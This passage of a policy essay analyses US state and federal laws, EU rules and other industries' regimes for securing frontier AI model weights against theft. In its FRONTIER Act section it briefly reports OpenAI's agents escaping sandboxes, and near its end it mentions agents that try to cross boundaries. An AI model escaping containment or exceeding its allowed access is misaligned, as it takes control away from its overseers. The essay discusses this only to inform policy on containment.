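The Illinois penalty is the least certain figure because it comes from Tech Jack Solutions, a website that advised readers to check it against the bill. The New York figures are a tenth of what the state originally planned, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. A $1 million penalty is less than 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company that could owe it for breaking its framework. Penalties for several violations could add up, but a penalty of this size would hardly affect a company's decision about whether to slow its research for the sake of security.

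All three laws require a large developer to disclose its security practices and then follow them. The text on the New York State Senate's website, for example, requires the company to "write, implement, comply with" and publish its framework. None of the laws specifies how strong the protection must be. Suppose one company promises SL2 and achieves it, while another promises SL4 but achieves only SL3. The second company's weights are safer, but it has broken its promise and possibly the law, so a cautious lawyer would advise both companies to promise less.

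Disclosure can still improve security indirectly, because customers and journalists can compare frameworks and a company may be embarrassed to publish a weak one. New York also requires developers to describe how they incorporate national and international standards, so NIST's overlays, once they exist, could influence the frameworks. A developer could presumably comply, though, by explaining why it had adopted only a small part of them.

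Illinois goes furthest because it requires outside audits, which Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes as a move from self-reported compliance to independent verification. New York's legislators also considered outside audits, but the final law omits them, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. An auditor in Illinois should be able to find out whether a company has implemented the access controls in its framework. However, a company that commits to very little in its framework could receive a favourable audit even if its model weights are easy to steal.

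The states' incident-reporting rules have a gap that matters more for theft. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains that these laws count an event as a critical safety incident only if it has caused actual harm, such as death, injury or loss of property. A developer that found a foreign service had copied its weights might therefore have no duty to report it until someone used the model to hurt people, when it would be too late to get the copy back.

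An earlier version of New York's law, also on the New York State Senate's website, would have avoided this. It counted theft of a frontier model's weights as a safety incident if the theft gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. In 2026 legislators brought the law closer to California's, which spares companies from having to follow two sets of rules, but in doing so they adopted California's weaker rule on this point.

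### What the federal government asks for

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on the security of advanced AI. MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, reports that the order directs agencies to develop a framework under which developers can give the government access to certain frontier models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. The framework is voluntary, like the White House accord that followed in September. The order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing or approval of new models.

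Government testers might find that a model is unusually good at hacking, which would be a reason to guard it carefully. But their tests would not show whether its developer can do so. Several of the proposals in Congress would also have models reviewed without requiring developers to secure them.

| Proposal | What it would do | Security requirements for developers |
|---|---|---|
| American AI Security Act | Require the National Security Agency (NSA) to review certain models before release | None; it reviews models |
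| SAFE AI Act, proposed by Senator Mark Warner | Create a process led by NIST for testing and verifying models | None described; it reviews models |
| AI Cyber Defense Act | Have NIST develop standards against one way of copying models | Voluntary only |
| FRONTIER Act | Require safety frameworks, audits and incident reports, depending on the developer's size | Binding for large developers |
| Anthropic's draft | Require testing, public reports and outside evaluation | Binding for the largest developers |

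Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November. The bill would give the NSA 30 days, extendable by another 30, to check whether a model could help with serious cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The developer would generally have to follow the agency's recommendations before releasing the model. Gottheimer argues that outside testing firms lack the capacity and security clearances to do these checks. The NSA knows a great deal about how states steal secrets, so it seems a waste that the bill has the agency check the model but not the defences around it.

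According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), Warner's proposal would also prohibit software meant to bypass AI safety controls. The ban might make it slightly riskier to sell tools for removing a stolen model's safeguards, but it would not deter a foreign intelligence service.

The AI Cyber Defense Act concerns "distillation attacks", in which an attacker sends a model many questions and trains another model on the replies, extracting the first model's abilities without accessing its weights. According to MeriTalk, NIST would work with industry to develop standards for detecting and preventing these attacks, and would have to publish the standards within a year of establishing them. The bill sets no deadline for developing them. Its definition of an AI company includes small developers and firms that build on others' models, but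 they would not have to follow the standards.

### The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's alternative

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in July, has three tiers.

- A frontier developer has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations.
- A large frontier developer has also earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous 36 months.
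- A very large one has earned more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion over the same period.

The bill would require a large developer to publish and follow a framework that includes "cybersecurity to secure nonpublic model weights" against unauthorised changes or transfers. This resembles the state laws, but a new official in the Department of Commerce, the Under Secretary for AI Security, would also have 180 days to set minimum requirements for the frameworks, including for cybersecurity. The bill does not specify a level of protection, so the Under Secretary could require, for instance, that models with certain abilities be protected against crime syndicates and insiders, or could require only "appropriate safeguards".

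The bill would require every large developer to have an annual outside audit of whether it follows its own framework. For the very large ones, a licensed independent verification organisation would also judge whether the framework and the company's practices ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This test is hard to apply to theft, because the thief gets the use of the model while other people bear the risk, and two competent assessors could reach very different answers.

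The bill would also close the gap in incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists unauthorised access to weights as a critical safety incident even if nobody is hurt. The penalty for breaking these rules would be up to $1 million per violation per day, so a company that hid a theft for a month could owe $30 million.

In August, after the attack on Hugging Face, Representative Suhas Subramanyam asked for language on containing AI systems to be added to the FRONTIER Act (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*). A rule about weights might not have covered the sandboxes that OpenAI's agents escaped from. Two other proposals that Crowell & Moring describe, the AI Agent Accountability Act and the CLAIM Act, would let victims sue the developers or operators of agents that hack them. Both would give developers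 a financial reason to build good sandboxes, a reason OpenAI mostly lacked, though neither specifies how to build them.

Anthropic began circulating its own draft bill in October. The bill would require frontier developers to "maintain a robust security programme", a company spokesperson told AFP, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*. Outside evaluators would review developers regularly and report any imminent danger to the Department of Commerce within 72 hours of completing an assessment. Developers could pay them as long as payment did not depend on the result, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*.

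Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called Anthropic's draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Anthropic's draft would let the government stop a model only by persuading a federal judge, while the FRONTIER Act would let the secretary of commerce issue an emergency order. Public accounts of the draft do not define "robust". Anthropic deserves some credit for proposing a binding duty that would apply to itself, though companies rarely propose rules they expect to break.

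Both the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft would override some state laws. Obernolte argues that companies need one national rule instead of a patchwork. In a letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups asked Congress not to trade strong state laws for weaker federal ones, and to have the government set mandatory standards. On weight security alone, the states would lose little under the FRONTIER Act, because they currently set no level of protection. The trade would be worse if the Under Secretary's minimum requirements had no substance, because the states could no longer fill the gap.

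None of these proposals had become law by early December 2026. Obernolte had hoped for a committee hearing in November and a vote in December (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The Democrats then won majorities in both houses. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan, Obernolte's Democratic co-author, was rewriting the FRONTIER Act to override only weaker state laws, and that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. Bills that do not pass before the new Congress meets in January will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

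### A laboratory with $80 million in revenue

Suppose the sixty-person laboratory earns $80 million a year and has spent $600 million on AI over the past three years. It trained its private model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations. The model is slightly less capable than the best in the world but more capable than any that people can download, and the laboratory sells access to it in Europe and in all three states.

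The EU's security duty applies in full to the laboratory because it used 20 times the threshold amount of computing power. With sixty employees and this revenue, it would probably count as a small mid-cap, so it might be allowed to file fewer reports if it signed the Code. It could be fined up to €15 million, roughly a fifth of its annual revenue. That limit applies because three per cent of its revenue would be only $2.4 million.

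In California, New York and Illinois, it is a frontier developer but not a large one. It has to publish a transparency report when it releases a new model and report critical safety incidents. It does not have to write a security framework or, in Illinois, hire an auditor, so it does not have to tell the public whether or how it protects the model's weights.

The original RAISE Act would have been stricter. It counted a company as large if the company had spent more than $100 million on computing power to train frontier models, according to the legal publisher JD Supra. The laboratory had probably passed that figure well before it earned $80 million. When New York switched to a revenue test, it removed the security duty for companies like this one.

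No binding federal security rule for AI developers applies to the laboratory. If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act as introduced, the laboratory would meet the revenue test for a large developer but fall $400 million short of the spending test. It would have to report a theft of its weights, but would not have to follow the government's minimum requirements for preventing one. Anthropic's draft would not cover it. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the framework behind that draft covers only developers of very large models with yearly AI revenue above $500 million or a yearly AI research budget above $1 billion.

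One expensive training run could push the laboratory over the FRONTIER Act's spending threshold. If that happened after the law's first year, the laboratory would have 90 days to publish a framework and hire an auditor. It could write the framework in that time but not build SL3 defences, so it could honestly promise very little at first.

An older Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would cover the laboratory immediately, because it applies to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. But it too provides for reviewing models. Developers would have to give the Department of Energy material such as code and weights on request, as Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* notes, and this would create another copy to protect.

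Better algorithms could also take the laboratory out of the American rules entirely. Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months. If that rate continues, a competitor could train an equally capable model nine months later with slightly less than 10²⁶ operations. The competitor would not be a frontier developer in any of the three states, though its model would still be far above the European threshold.

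### Why legislators exempt smaller firms

The simplest argument for exempting smaller firms is cost. Suppose that a security programme able to stop professional criminals costs $10 million a year, whoever runs it. That is 12.5% of the laboratory's revenue, but 2% for a company that earns $500 million and 0.2% for one that earns $5 billion. Larger companies would spend more because they have more to protect, but probably not in proportion to their revenue. The same legal duty might therefore threaten a small company's survival.

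Compliance takes staff time, because someone has to write the framework, deal with the auditor and keep the records. In a company of sixty people, that person may be the engineer who would otherwise install updates. Representative Scott Franklin, a co-sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, argues that "not every AI developer should be regulated the same way" (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). Most small developers never train anything that a foreign state would want to steal, so he is right that they should not need a licensed verifier.

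High costs can also protect established companies from competition. In *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, the conservative newsletter Amuse on X asks whether a new laboratory could understand its obligations, budget for them and meet them before its money runs out. It imagines a city where only three firms may inspect bridges and every appointment takes nine months, so the shortage of inspectors has much the same effect as a ban on new bridges. AI auditors are already scarce, so this worry is realistic. It is a good reason to start with the companies that have the most dangerous models, which are mostly also the richest.

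Revenue is also easy to measure. Companies already calculate it, whereas experts disagree about how dangerous a model is. With a clear threshold, regulators and companies don't have to argue about who is covered, and a company can see a year ahead that it is approaching the threshold.

### Why revenue is a poor guide to danger

A stolen model is equally dangerous whether its owner earned $80 million or $80 billion. A size threshold can also direct attackers to the companies with the fewest defences. If a large developer has a 4% chance of having its weights stolen in a given year, and a small developer with an equally dangerous model has a 10% chance, there is a 13.6% chance of at least one theft, assuming the two risks are independent.

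| Whom the rule covers (invented figures) | Large developer's risk | Small developer's risk | Chance that at least one model is stolen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 4% | 10% | 13.6% |
| Large developer only | 1% | 10% | 10.9% |
| Small developer only | 4% | 4% | 7.8% |

In this example, bringing the small developer up to the large one's old standard does more good than making the large one excellent. Covering only the large one helps even less if thieves who fail there then try the small one. The figures depend on the small developer being able to reduce its risk to 4%, which defenders of size thresholds would dispute. A rule that the small developer could not afford to follow would leave its weights as exposed as before, or drive it out of business.

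Revenue is also a poor measure of how much money a company has. *The best AI bill Congress hasn't introduced yet*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that a revenue test can exempt a very well-funded laboratory that has not started selling anything, such as OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever's company, Safe Superintelligence. The FRONTIER Act has this problem because it counts a developer as large only if it meets both the revenue test and the spending test. A laboratory that had spent $5 billion and earned nothing would not have to secure its weights, although it could afford to.

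An easy fix to this part of the bill would be to count a developer as large once it passes either test. A rich laboratory could then not avoid the duty by postponing its first sale. Anthropic's framework already works this way, though its spending threshold is much higher.

How much this matters depends on how many small companies hold dangerous models. The LessWrong post, which generally approves of tiers, suggests that nearly every developer is now either large or irrelevant. If so, the thresholds leave out very little today. The sixty-person laboratory would be rare, because few companies can afford to train close to the frontier without large revenue or large investors. But this argument becomes weaker each year as algorithms improve, and DeepSeek was already an exception in early 2025.

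The FRONTIER Act requires the Under Secretary to set its thresholds so that they include the developers whose activities present catastrophic risk, taking better algorithms and hardware into account. However, it gives her the power only to raise the thresholds, so she could not lower them as needed if dangerous models became cheaper to train.

### Basing the duty on what a model can do

A legislature could instead require developers to protect a model once it has certain abilities, such as helping an amateur make a biological weapon. The law would then cover a small company with a dangerous model but not a large company with a harmless one. Most of the leading developers already organise their own safety frameworks around such abilities.

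One difficulty is that someone has to measure the abilities. Good tests are expensive, and a developer that will face costly duties if its model does well has a reason to test less thoroughly. An outside tester would be more reliable, but the people who can test models are often the same auditors who are too scarce to check security. Timing is also a problem, because a developer learns what a model can do only after training much of it, and by then the weights exist and someone could steal them.

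Computing power is a rougher measure, but a developer knows it before training starts. The EU starts from computing power but lets evidence of what a model can do override the threshold. The Code also lifts the duty for models weaker than a downloadable one, because their theft would no longer make much difference.

This is a better way to decide who must protect their weights than a revenue test. However, 10²⁵ operations is a low threshold by current standards, so developers of fairly ordinary models will have to spend time arguing that those models are harmless. That is a smaller mistake than leaving a dangerous model unprotected, and the Commission can correct it by raising the threshold.

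The EU has done less about the cost to small firms. Revenue would be a reasonable basis for setting fines and for deciding which firms can file simpler reports or get public money towards an audit. A legislature could help the sixty-person laboratory in these ways and still require it to secure its weights to the same standard as a larger competitor with an equally dangerous model.

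## What other industries' security rules achieved

The laws on AI security are too new to have much of a record. Other industries have had security rules for decades, some from governments and others from trade associations or large customers. In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) examined several of these regimes for RAND to see what AI developers and legislators could borrow.

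The researchers count seven American cases, although one of their tables lists eight. The cases cover chemical plants, electricity, nuclear power, government contractors, cloud services, health records and payment cards. The researchers also interviewed 17 people from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity in early 2025. Few of the interviewees worked at an AI developer at the time, and some federal officials were reluctant to talk during a change of administration. A more serious limit is that there is little public data on how secure the regulated companies are, so the researchers drew no firm conclusions about which kind of regime protects best.

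They could judge little besides compliance. They found that regimes worked less well when any of four elements was weak, and their cases include a failure of each one.

- **Institutional capacity.** The health privacy law HIPAA covers more than a million organisations. Between 2010 and 2023 its investigative staff fell by 30%, at one point to 60 people, while incidents and complaints rose.
- **Requirements.** The Department of Homeland Security had not updated its cybersecurity guidance for high-risk chemical plants in more than a decade, and some plants found it no longer relevant.
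- **Verification.** HIPAA's regulator at first relied mainly on organisations assessing themselves. When it began auditing a sample, it found that many lacked basic safeguards.
- **Enforcement.** The electricity industry's own body could not punish companies that ignored its standards until Congress gave it that power in 2005.

Four regimes, two of them from outside RAND's set, show what happens under different kinds of pressure.

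| Regime | What it protects | Who checks | What a company can lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment card standard | Card data | Outside assessors, automated scans, or the company itself | The ability to take cards |
| Defence contractor certification | Sensitive but unclassified military information | Once the company itself, now often an outside assessor | Defence contracts |
| Responsible Care in the 1990s | Health, safety and the environment near chemical plants | The company itself | Membership of a trade association, in theory |
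| Institute of Nuclear Power Operations | Safe running of reactors | The institute, with staff from other plants | Standing among its peers, and its licence if the regulator steps in |

### Payment cards: a rule backed by contract

A shop that stores card numbers carelessly can cause losses for banks and cardholders, much as a careless airline endangers other airlines that accept its bags. After widespread fraud, the card industry wrote the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS). Its 12 main requirements include encrypting card numbers sent over the internet, restricting who can see them and testing systems regularly.

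Card networks enforce the standard through their contracts with banks, which pass the duty on to merchants. A shop that cannot take cards loses much of its trade, so few can risk ignoring the rule. The council that publishes the standard does not enforce it, as its chief technology officer explained in *Council CTO on Verizon's 2018 Payment Security Report* (PCI Security Standards Council, 2018).

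Even so, many organisations let their controls lapse. Verizon, which sells assessments against the standard, has long published the share of organisations that have every control in place when an assessor looks before the final annual check. The share was 11.1% in 2013, according to eWeek's *PCI DSS Compliance Is Low but Shows Improvement* (2014). It peaked at 55.4% in 2016 and then fell in each of the next three years, to 27.9% in 2019, according to Security Management's *Payment Problems*. Verizon (2022) put it at 43.4% for 2020.

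These figures overstate the problem, because an organisation that lacks one control counts as failing. Verizon's *2024 Payment Security Report* (2024) found that only 52.4% of organisations fully met the requirement on secure software in 2023, yet just 5.3% of the controls under it were missing. Some of the gaps were still important. About a quarter of organisations did not fully meet the rule on protecting software against known flaws, which is the kind of gap an automated attacker looks for.

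The year-to-year changes deserve little weight. Verizon's percentages are consistent with samples of only about 35 organisations in 2022 and 65 in 2023, so a ten-point change could easily be chance.

None of this measures whether thieves stole fewer card numbers. Verizon complains that many organisations took a "fire and forget" approach, installing controls without testing them. Mitch and colleagues cite independent tests in which some scanning tools used for certification missed known flaws. Companies sometimes received certificates despite serious weaknesses.

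The fact that a breached company had broken the card networks' security rules does not show that the rules prevent breaches. If half of all companies have let some control lapse, about half of breached companies will have done so even if the controls are useless. Comparing the breach rates of compliant and non-compliant companies of similar size over several years would give better evidence. The card networks are well placed to collect this data, since stolen cards eventually produce fraudulent payments. Encrypting card numbers has probably prevented some theft, but the compliance figures cannot show how much.

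The standard lets a small merchant have a payment company handle its card numbers, so the merchant holds almost nothing worth stealing. Small AI developers have no equivalent option, because a developer that rents its computers still has to protect its weights.

### Defence contractors: from promises to inspections

The US Department of Defense requires contractors to protect sensitive unclassified information on their own systems. For years it let them vouch for their own compliance. In 2019 its inspector general audited a sample and found that contractors did not consistently apply the required controls. Some lacked multifactor authentication, handled known vulnerabilities poorly or protected sensitive information inadequately.

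The department now runs the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), whose current version requires many contractors to pass an outside assessment to stay eligible for contracts. The 2019 audit is good evidence that self-certification had failed. It is evidence of poor security as well as noncompliance, because a missing second login factor is a weakness whatever the rules require.

Mitch and colleagues offer no results on whether certification has reduced spying. Certified contractors should at least do better than they did before certification when a skilled tester tries to break in without warning. Counterintelligence agencies might also know whether foreign weapons programmes are still receiving stolen designs, but they would be unlikely to publish it.

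The cost of complying falls hardest on small firms. Many businesses, particularly start-ups with fewer than 50 employees, told researchers and officials that the rules for defence contractors were a significant barrier to entering the market. They have to pay for the first round of changes, then for upgrades, training and repeat assessments, and often have no security team to manage this. Some have given up defence work or never sought it. The government offers free counselling and training. Mitch and colleagues give no figures for what compliance costs or how many firms have left.

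When a contractor with weak security leaves, competition falls, but security improves because the contractor stops receiving the department's information. An AI developer that gives up government work, however, still has its model weights, which are as easy to steal as before.

### Responsible Care: self-regulation without sanctions

The American chemical industry created Responsible Care in October 1989, five years after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990, and most of the public did not distinguish one chemical company from another. Jennifer Nash argues that trade associations impose such codes mainly in industries that people consider unsafe or untrustworthy.

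Every member of the Chemical Manufacturers Association had to adopt the programme, which included over 100 management practices but set no targets for emissions. A company that promised continuing reductions could meet the pollution code by redesigning its factory or by using less office paper. Each year, members assessed their own progress and sent in a report signed by their chief executive. The association could expel a member for persistent violations but had never done so when two business scholars studied the results.

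King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) compared the programme's members with other chemical companies. The study had an unusually good measure, because American factories have had to report their releases of toxic chemicals to the government since 1987. The data covered 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies, from 1987 to 1996. Of these companies, 130 were members in 1990 and 160 by 1996.

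The study weighted each of 246 substances by its toxicity, because adding up pounds of chemicals would have been misleading. A pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. The study then estimated how much a plant of a given size in a given part of the industry would normally emit, and scored each plant by how far it was above or below that figure. This made it possible to compare a plant with similar plants, and a company's improvement with that of companies outside the programme.

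Members tended to be large, well known and focused on chemicals. They were also dirtier than their peers. This fits the idea that companies with poor records had the most to gain from a respectable label, though they may also have had the most to learn. King and Lenox found no evidence that membership made companies improve faster, and concluded that effective self-regulation is hard to maintain without explicit sanctions.

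The comparison has weaknesses. Companies reported their own emissions, and emissions are a poor measure of the risk of another Bhopal. The programme also told members to help suppliers and customers improve, so if outsiders learned from members, the comparison would understate the benefit. The comparison is still much better evidence than a before-and-after figure would have been. The whole industry was getting cleaner, which Lenox put down mainly to public pressure and more efficient production, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). Anyone who looked only at members would have seen their emissions fall and might have credited the programme.

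*The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) describes three problems for any self-regulation scheme. In adverse selection, the worst companies join to hide among the good ones. In moral hazard, a company joins and then stops trying, because nobody can see what it does. In free riding, outsiders benefit from the industry's better reputation without contributing to it.

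By 2002 the association had added a mandatory security programme with outside verification. King later wrote in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, published by the Tuck School of Business, that a federal report credited the study with a direct role in improving Responsible Care. He thinks programmes work better with impartial checks, a forum for changing the rules, and pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation. The penalty can therefore come from outside the trade association.

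Signatories of the White House accord promised to hire outside auditors, which Responsible Care did not originally require, but they face no formal penalty either.

### Nuclear operators: peers with a regulator behind them

American nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island. Its inspection teams include people who run other reactors, so they know what a well-run plant looks like and are hard to fool with paperwork.

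INPO cannot close a plant, but an operator that ignores its peers there risks action by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which can suspend or revoke the plant's licence. According to King and Lenox, INPO had twice shown the commission its assessment of a plant. The commission then made its own inspections and in one case ordered a shutdown.

This is encouraging, but it is stronger evidence that the threat worked than that accidents became less common. Reactors also became safer after 1979 for other reasons, such as new government rules and better training. INPO covered almost every operator, so there is no outside group to compare them with, as there was in chemicals. INPO also deals mainly with safe operation rather than with adversaries such as spies, who might study the inspection schedule.

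Peer inspection would be harder to arrange among AI developers than among nuclear utilities. For much of INPO's history, most American utilities sold electricity in separate territories and lost little by showing one another their control rooms. An OpenAI engineer inspecting Anthropic's research systems would see what a close competitor was working on. The inspectors would probably have to come from a body with no models of its own, and would then lack some of the practical knowledge that makes peers useful as inspectors.

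The nuclear and AI industries share one motive. A serious accident at any reactor could have turned the public against all of them, and a disaster involving one company's stolen model might turn the public against AI. But a theft that a foreign intelligence service kept secret would not cause that reaction.

### RAND's three designs for AI

Mitch and colleagues sketch three hypothetical regimes that would impose common security requirements on AI developers. The numbers in them are illustrative.

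| | Government-enforced standards | Authorisation for federal use | Industry-led certification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers in three tiers, by training compute | Developers whose models federal agencies use | Developers that choose to join |
| Who runs it | A new institute in the Department of Commerce | The existing programme for approving cloud services | A consortium of developers and security experts |
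| Level of security | A baseline that could resemble SL3, and outcomes at SL3 to SL4 | From SL1–SL3 up to SL5, as the government's data becomes more sensitive | Set by the members |
| Who checks | Government inspectors and testers | Accredited outside assessors | Outside auditors, with a committee deciding on certificates |
| Penalties | Fines, a halt to training or deployment, publicity | Loss of authorisation | Loss of certificate, publicity |

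The government-enforced regime would cover the sixty-person laboratory that the American state laws exempt from their security duties. The laboratory used twice the 10²⁶ operations at which the regime's top tier starts, so it would have to write a plan for resisting attacks by nation-states, undergo regular audits, and let government testers try to break in. It might not have to pay for the testing, since federal agencies already do such work free for defence contractors.

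Fines for the worst violations would start at $10 million, with perhaps another $5 million a day until the company fixed the problem. A footnote suggests capping the total at a share of revenue, such as 2%. For a laboratory with $80 million in revenue, the cap would be $1.6 million. That is much less than a serious security programme costs, so the power to halt the laboratory's training would matter more than the fines.

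The same design looks too strict for the smallest developers. Every developer it covers, including those below 10²³ operations, would have to meet the baseline, which Mitch and colleagues suggest could resemble SL3. On RAND's scale, SL3 includes an insider-threat programme, which makes no sense for a developer working alone. These small developers would also certify their own compliance, the method that failed for health records and defence contractors. Setting a lower baseline for them would fix most of these problems.

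Authorisation for federal use has the opposite problem, because it requires more security than anyone can now provide. A model that handled law-enforcement data would need SL4, and one that analysed secret intelligence would need SL5. The leading developers are reportedly at or just below SL3. Agencies would have to stop using the best models for this work or ignore the rule. Some might ignore it, since some agencies used uncertified cloud services when the existing cloud programme was slow to approve new ones.

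Industry-led certification would bind only its members. Members would have to accept the auditors' findings, and the consortium could publish their failures, but a member that disliked the rules could leave.

### What the ratings can tell us

RAND's fourth option is self-regulation combined with voluntary help from government. Mitch and colleagues rate all four.

| Option | Security achieved | Likelihood of compliance | Success in limiting the burden on industry |
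|---|---|---|---|
| Government-enforced standards | High | High | Low |
| Authorisation for federal use | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Industry-led certification | Medium-low | Medium-low | High |
| Self-regulation with government cooperation | Low | Low | High |

These ratings are the researchers' judgements. Nobody has built any of the three regimes, and the researchers could not tell from their case studies which existing regimes gave the best security. The security and compliance ratings are identical in every row, apparently because the security rating already accounts for how many developers would take part, so the compliance column adds little. The researchers are not quite consistent about the burden of industry-led certification, which they call "moderate" in a later table.

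I would read the top rating for government standards, "high", as what a well-staffed regulator with lasting authority might achieve. HIPAA had a clear legal mandate but too few investigators. The federal rules for securing chemical plants, another of RAND's cases, have been unenforceable since their legal authority expired in 2023.

In the electricity industry, an industry body writes the standards, and the federal government approves them and makes them mandatory. This differs from all four options. It keeps the engineers' knowledge and adds a penalty for breaking the rules, although a 2019 federal review found that the standards still did not fully cover leading guidance on good practice. This arrangement seems a closer model for AI than a consortium with no legal power.

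### Where the comparison breaks down

AI has few frontier developers, so a regulator could visit each of them several times a year, which the staff who enforce HIPAA could never do with a million health organisations. But having so few developers also makes expulsion harder. An industry body with 180 chemical companies can remove one without much trouble, while a body with six members would lose much of its purpose if it expelled the largest.

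There are also too few AI developers to repeat the Responsible Care study. Statistics will not show whether a rule reduced theft from five or six companies, especially when a successful thief leaves no sign. Unannounced break-in tests would be more informative. If the same testers reached the weights at four of six companies before a rule and at one after it, that would be better evidence than compliance reports. The testers would have to keep up with real attackers.

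Another difficulty is that AI changes faster than security standards. One version of the card standard was in force from January 2019, before OpenAI had announced GPT-2, until March 2024, when GPT-4 was a year old. Shops changed much less over those five years. Rapid change favours rules that specify the result, such as keeping a certain attacker away from the weights, and leave the methods open. But Mitch and colleagues found that flexible rules are harder on small organisations, which lack the staff to assess their own risks and write a convincing plan. A small developer may be better off with a list that says exactly what to do, even if part of it is out of date.

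The attackers differ too. Card thieves have to use what they steal, so banks notice, while a state that steals a model can keep the theft secret. Rules that were good enough for card data may only help an AI developer stop its less dangerous attackers.

### Who could cut off a developer?

Mitch and colleagues argue that industry-led regimes depend on powers authorised by government, which the AI sector lacks. This is true of electricity but less convincing for payment cards, where enforcement relies mostly on contracts. A private company can enforce a standard if, like the card networks, it sells something nearly everyone needs and is harmed when its customers are careless.

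Cloud hosts have leverage over small AI developers, which usually have to rent the computers they need for training. A host's contract could require multifactor login, tested limits on outgoing data and an outside audit, and the host could suspend a customer that refused. Such contracts might reach a sixty-person laboratory sooner than any law would.

But a host loses little when someone steals a customer's weights, and would lose a lot of revenue by dropping the customer. The largest developers have their own data centres or several hosts competing for their business. Some hosts own shares in developers or build rival models, so suspending a developer could look like an attack on a competitor. A strict host would also lose customers to lax ones, unless all hosts adopted the same terms or a law required them to.

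Large customers, such as the defence department, have a better record of imposing rules. Federal agencies can currently use leading models through approved cloud services even if the developers don't apply the full set of controls to their own internal systems. The federal government could extend its demands to the places where developers build their models.

A customer's threat works only on a company that needs the business. Suppose a tenth of each developer's revenue comes from federal agencies and an adequate security programme costs $10 million a year. A developer with $5 billion in revenue would risk $500 million by refusing, so it would comply. The sixty-person laboratory would risk $8 million, and could save money by giving up the contracts. The threat also has to be believable, and an agency that thinks one company's model is far better than the rest will be tempted to grant that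 company an exception.

Insurers could put pressure on companies that sell nothing to the government. The American nuclear operators' mutual insurer has used INPO's ratings in setting its premiums, which gives a plant's managers a financial reason to seek good ratings from their peers. An insurer of AI developers could use audit results in the same way.

An insurer would, however, charge only for losses it might have to pay. Suppose the laboratory could cut its yearly chance of losing its weights from 10% to 4%, and that a theft would cost it $50 million and everyone else $5 billion. Its expected loss would fall by $3 million a year, so even a perfectly informed insurer would take at most that much off the premium, and the $10 million programme would not pay for itself. If the law also made the laboratory liable for the harm to others, its expected loss would fall by $303 million a year.

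A company that earns $80 million could not pay $5 billion in damages and might go bankrupt. A legislature would have to make it carry enough insurance before training such a model, much as drivers must before using a road. Insurers would then have a reason to inspect its defences and could refuse to cover it. They have almost no past thefts of this kind to base prices on, so their first premiums would be guesses, and the most cautious insurers would probably not offer cover.

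## Pooled security: information-sharing, cloud hosting and government help

If an insurer or a regulator persuaded the sixty-person laboratory to adopt a standard, the laboratory would still need people to implement it. It would have to hire them or share them with other companies.

Sharing makes sense because many security costs are fixed. If five people at one monitoring desk could watch ten laboratories, each laboratory would pay for half a person. But the desk's staff would have to read all ten laboratories' logs, and each laboratory would still need someone to act on their calls.

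### How a sharing centre works

Many American industries have an information sharing and analysis center (ISAC), through which companies warn one another about attacks. A member that notices a hostile internet address or a suspicious email reports it, and the ISAC's analysts check the report and alert the other members.

Mitch and colleagues describe how the government could take part. Suppose an intelligence agency learns that someone is sending AI developers deceptive emails to steal their passwords. It writes a "tearline", a version of the warning that leaves out the secret sources, and a lead agency sends this to the developers. Their security teams search their records for signs of the campaign and report back, even if they find nothing. The lead agency passes the anonymised answers to the intelligence agencies and later sends more detail to the companies that found something. A laboratory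 with no security team could receive the warning but would struggle to search its records.

A centre for AI would also have to deal with how agents behave. On 4 August 2026, members of Nvidia's Open Secure AI Alliance proposed a Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*. Companies would confidentially report incidents and near misses, and no single vendor would control the findings. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs expects the near misses to be the most valuable, because nobody publishes a report about an agent that tries to cross a boundary and fails.

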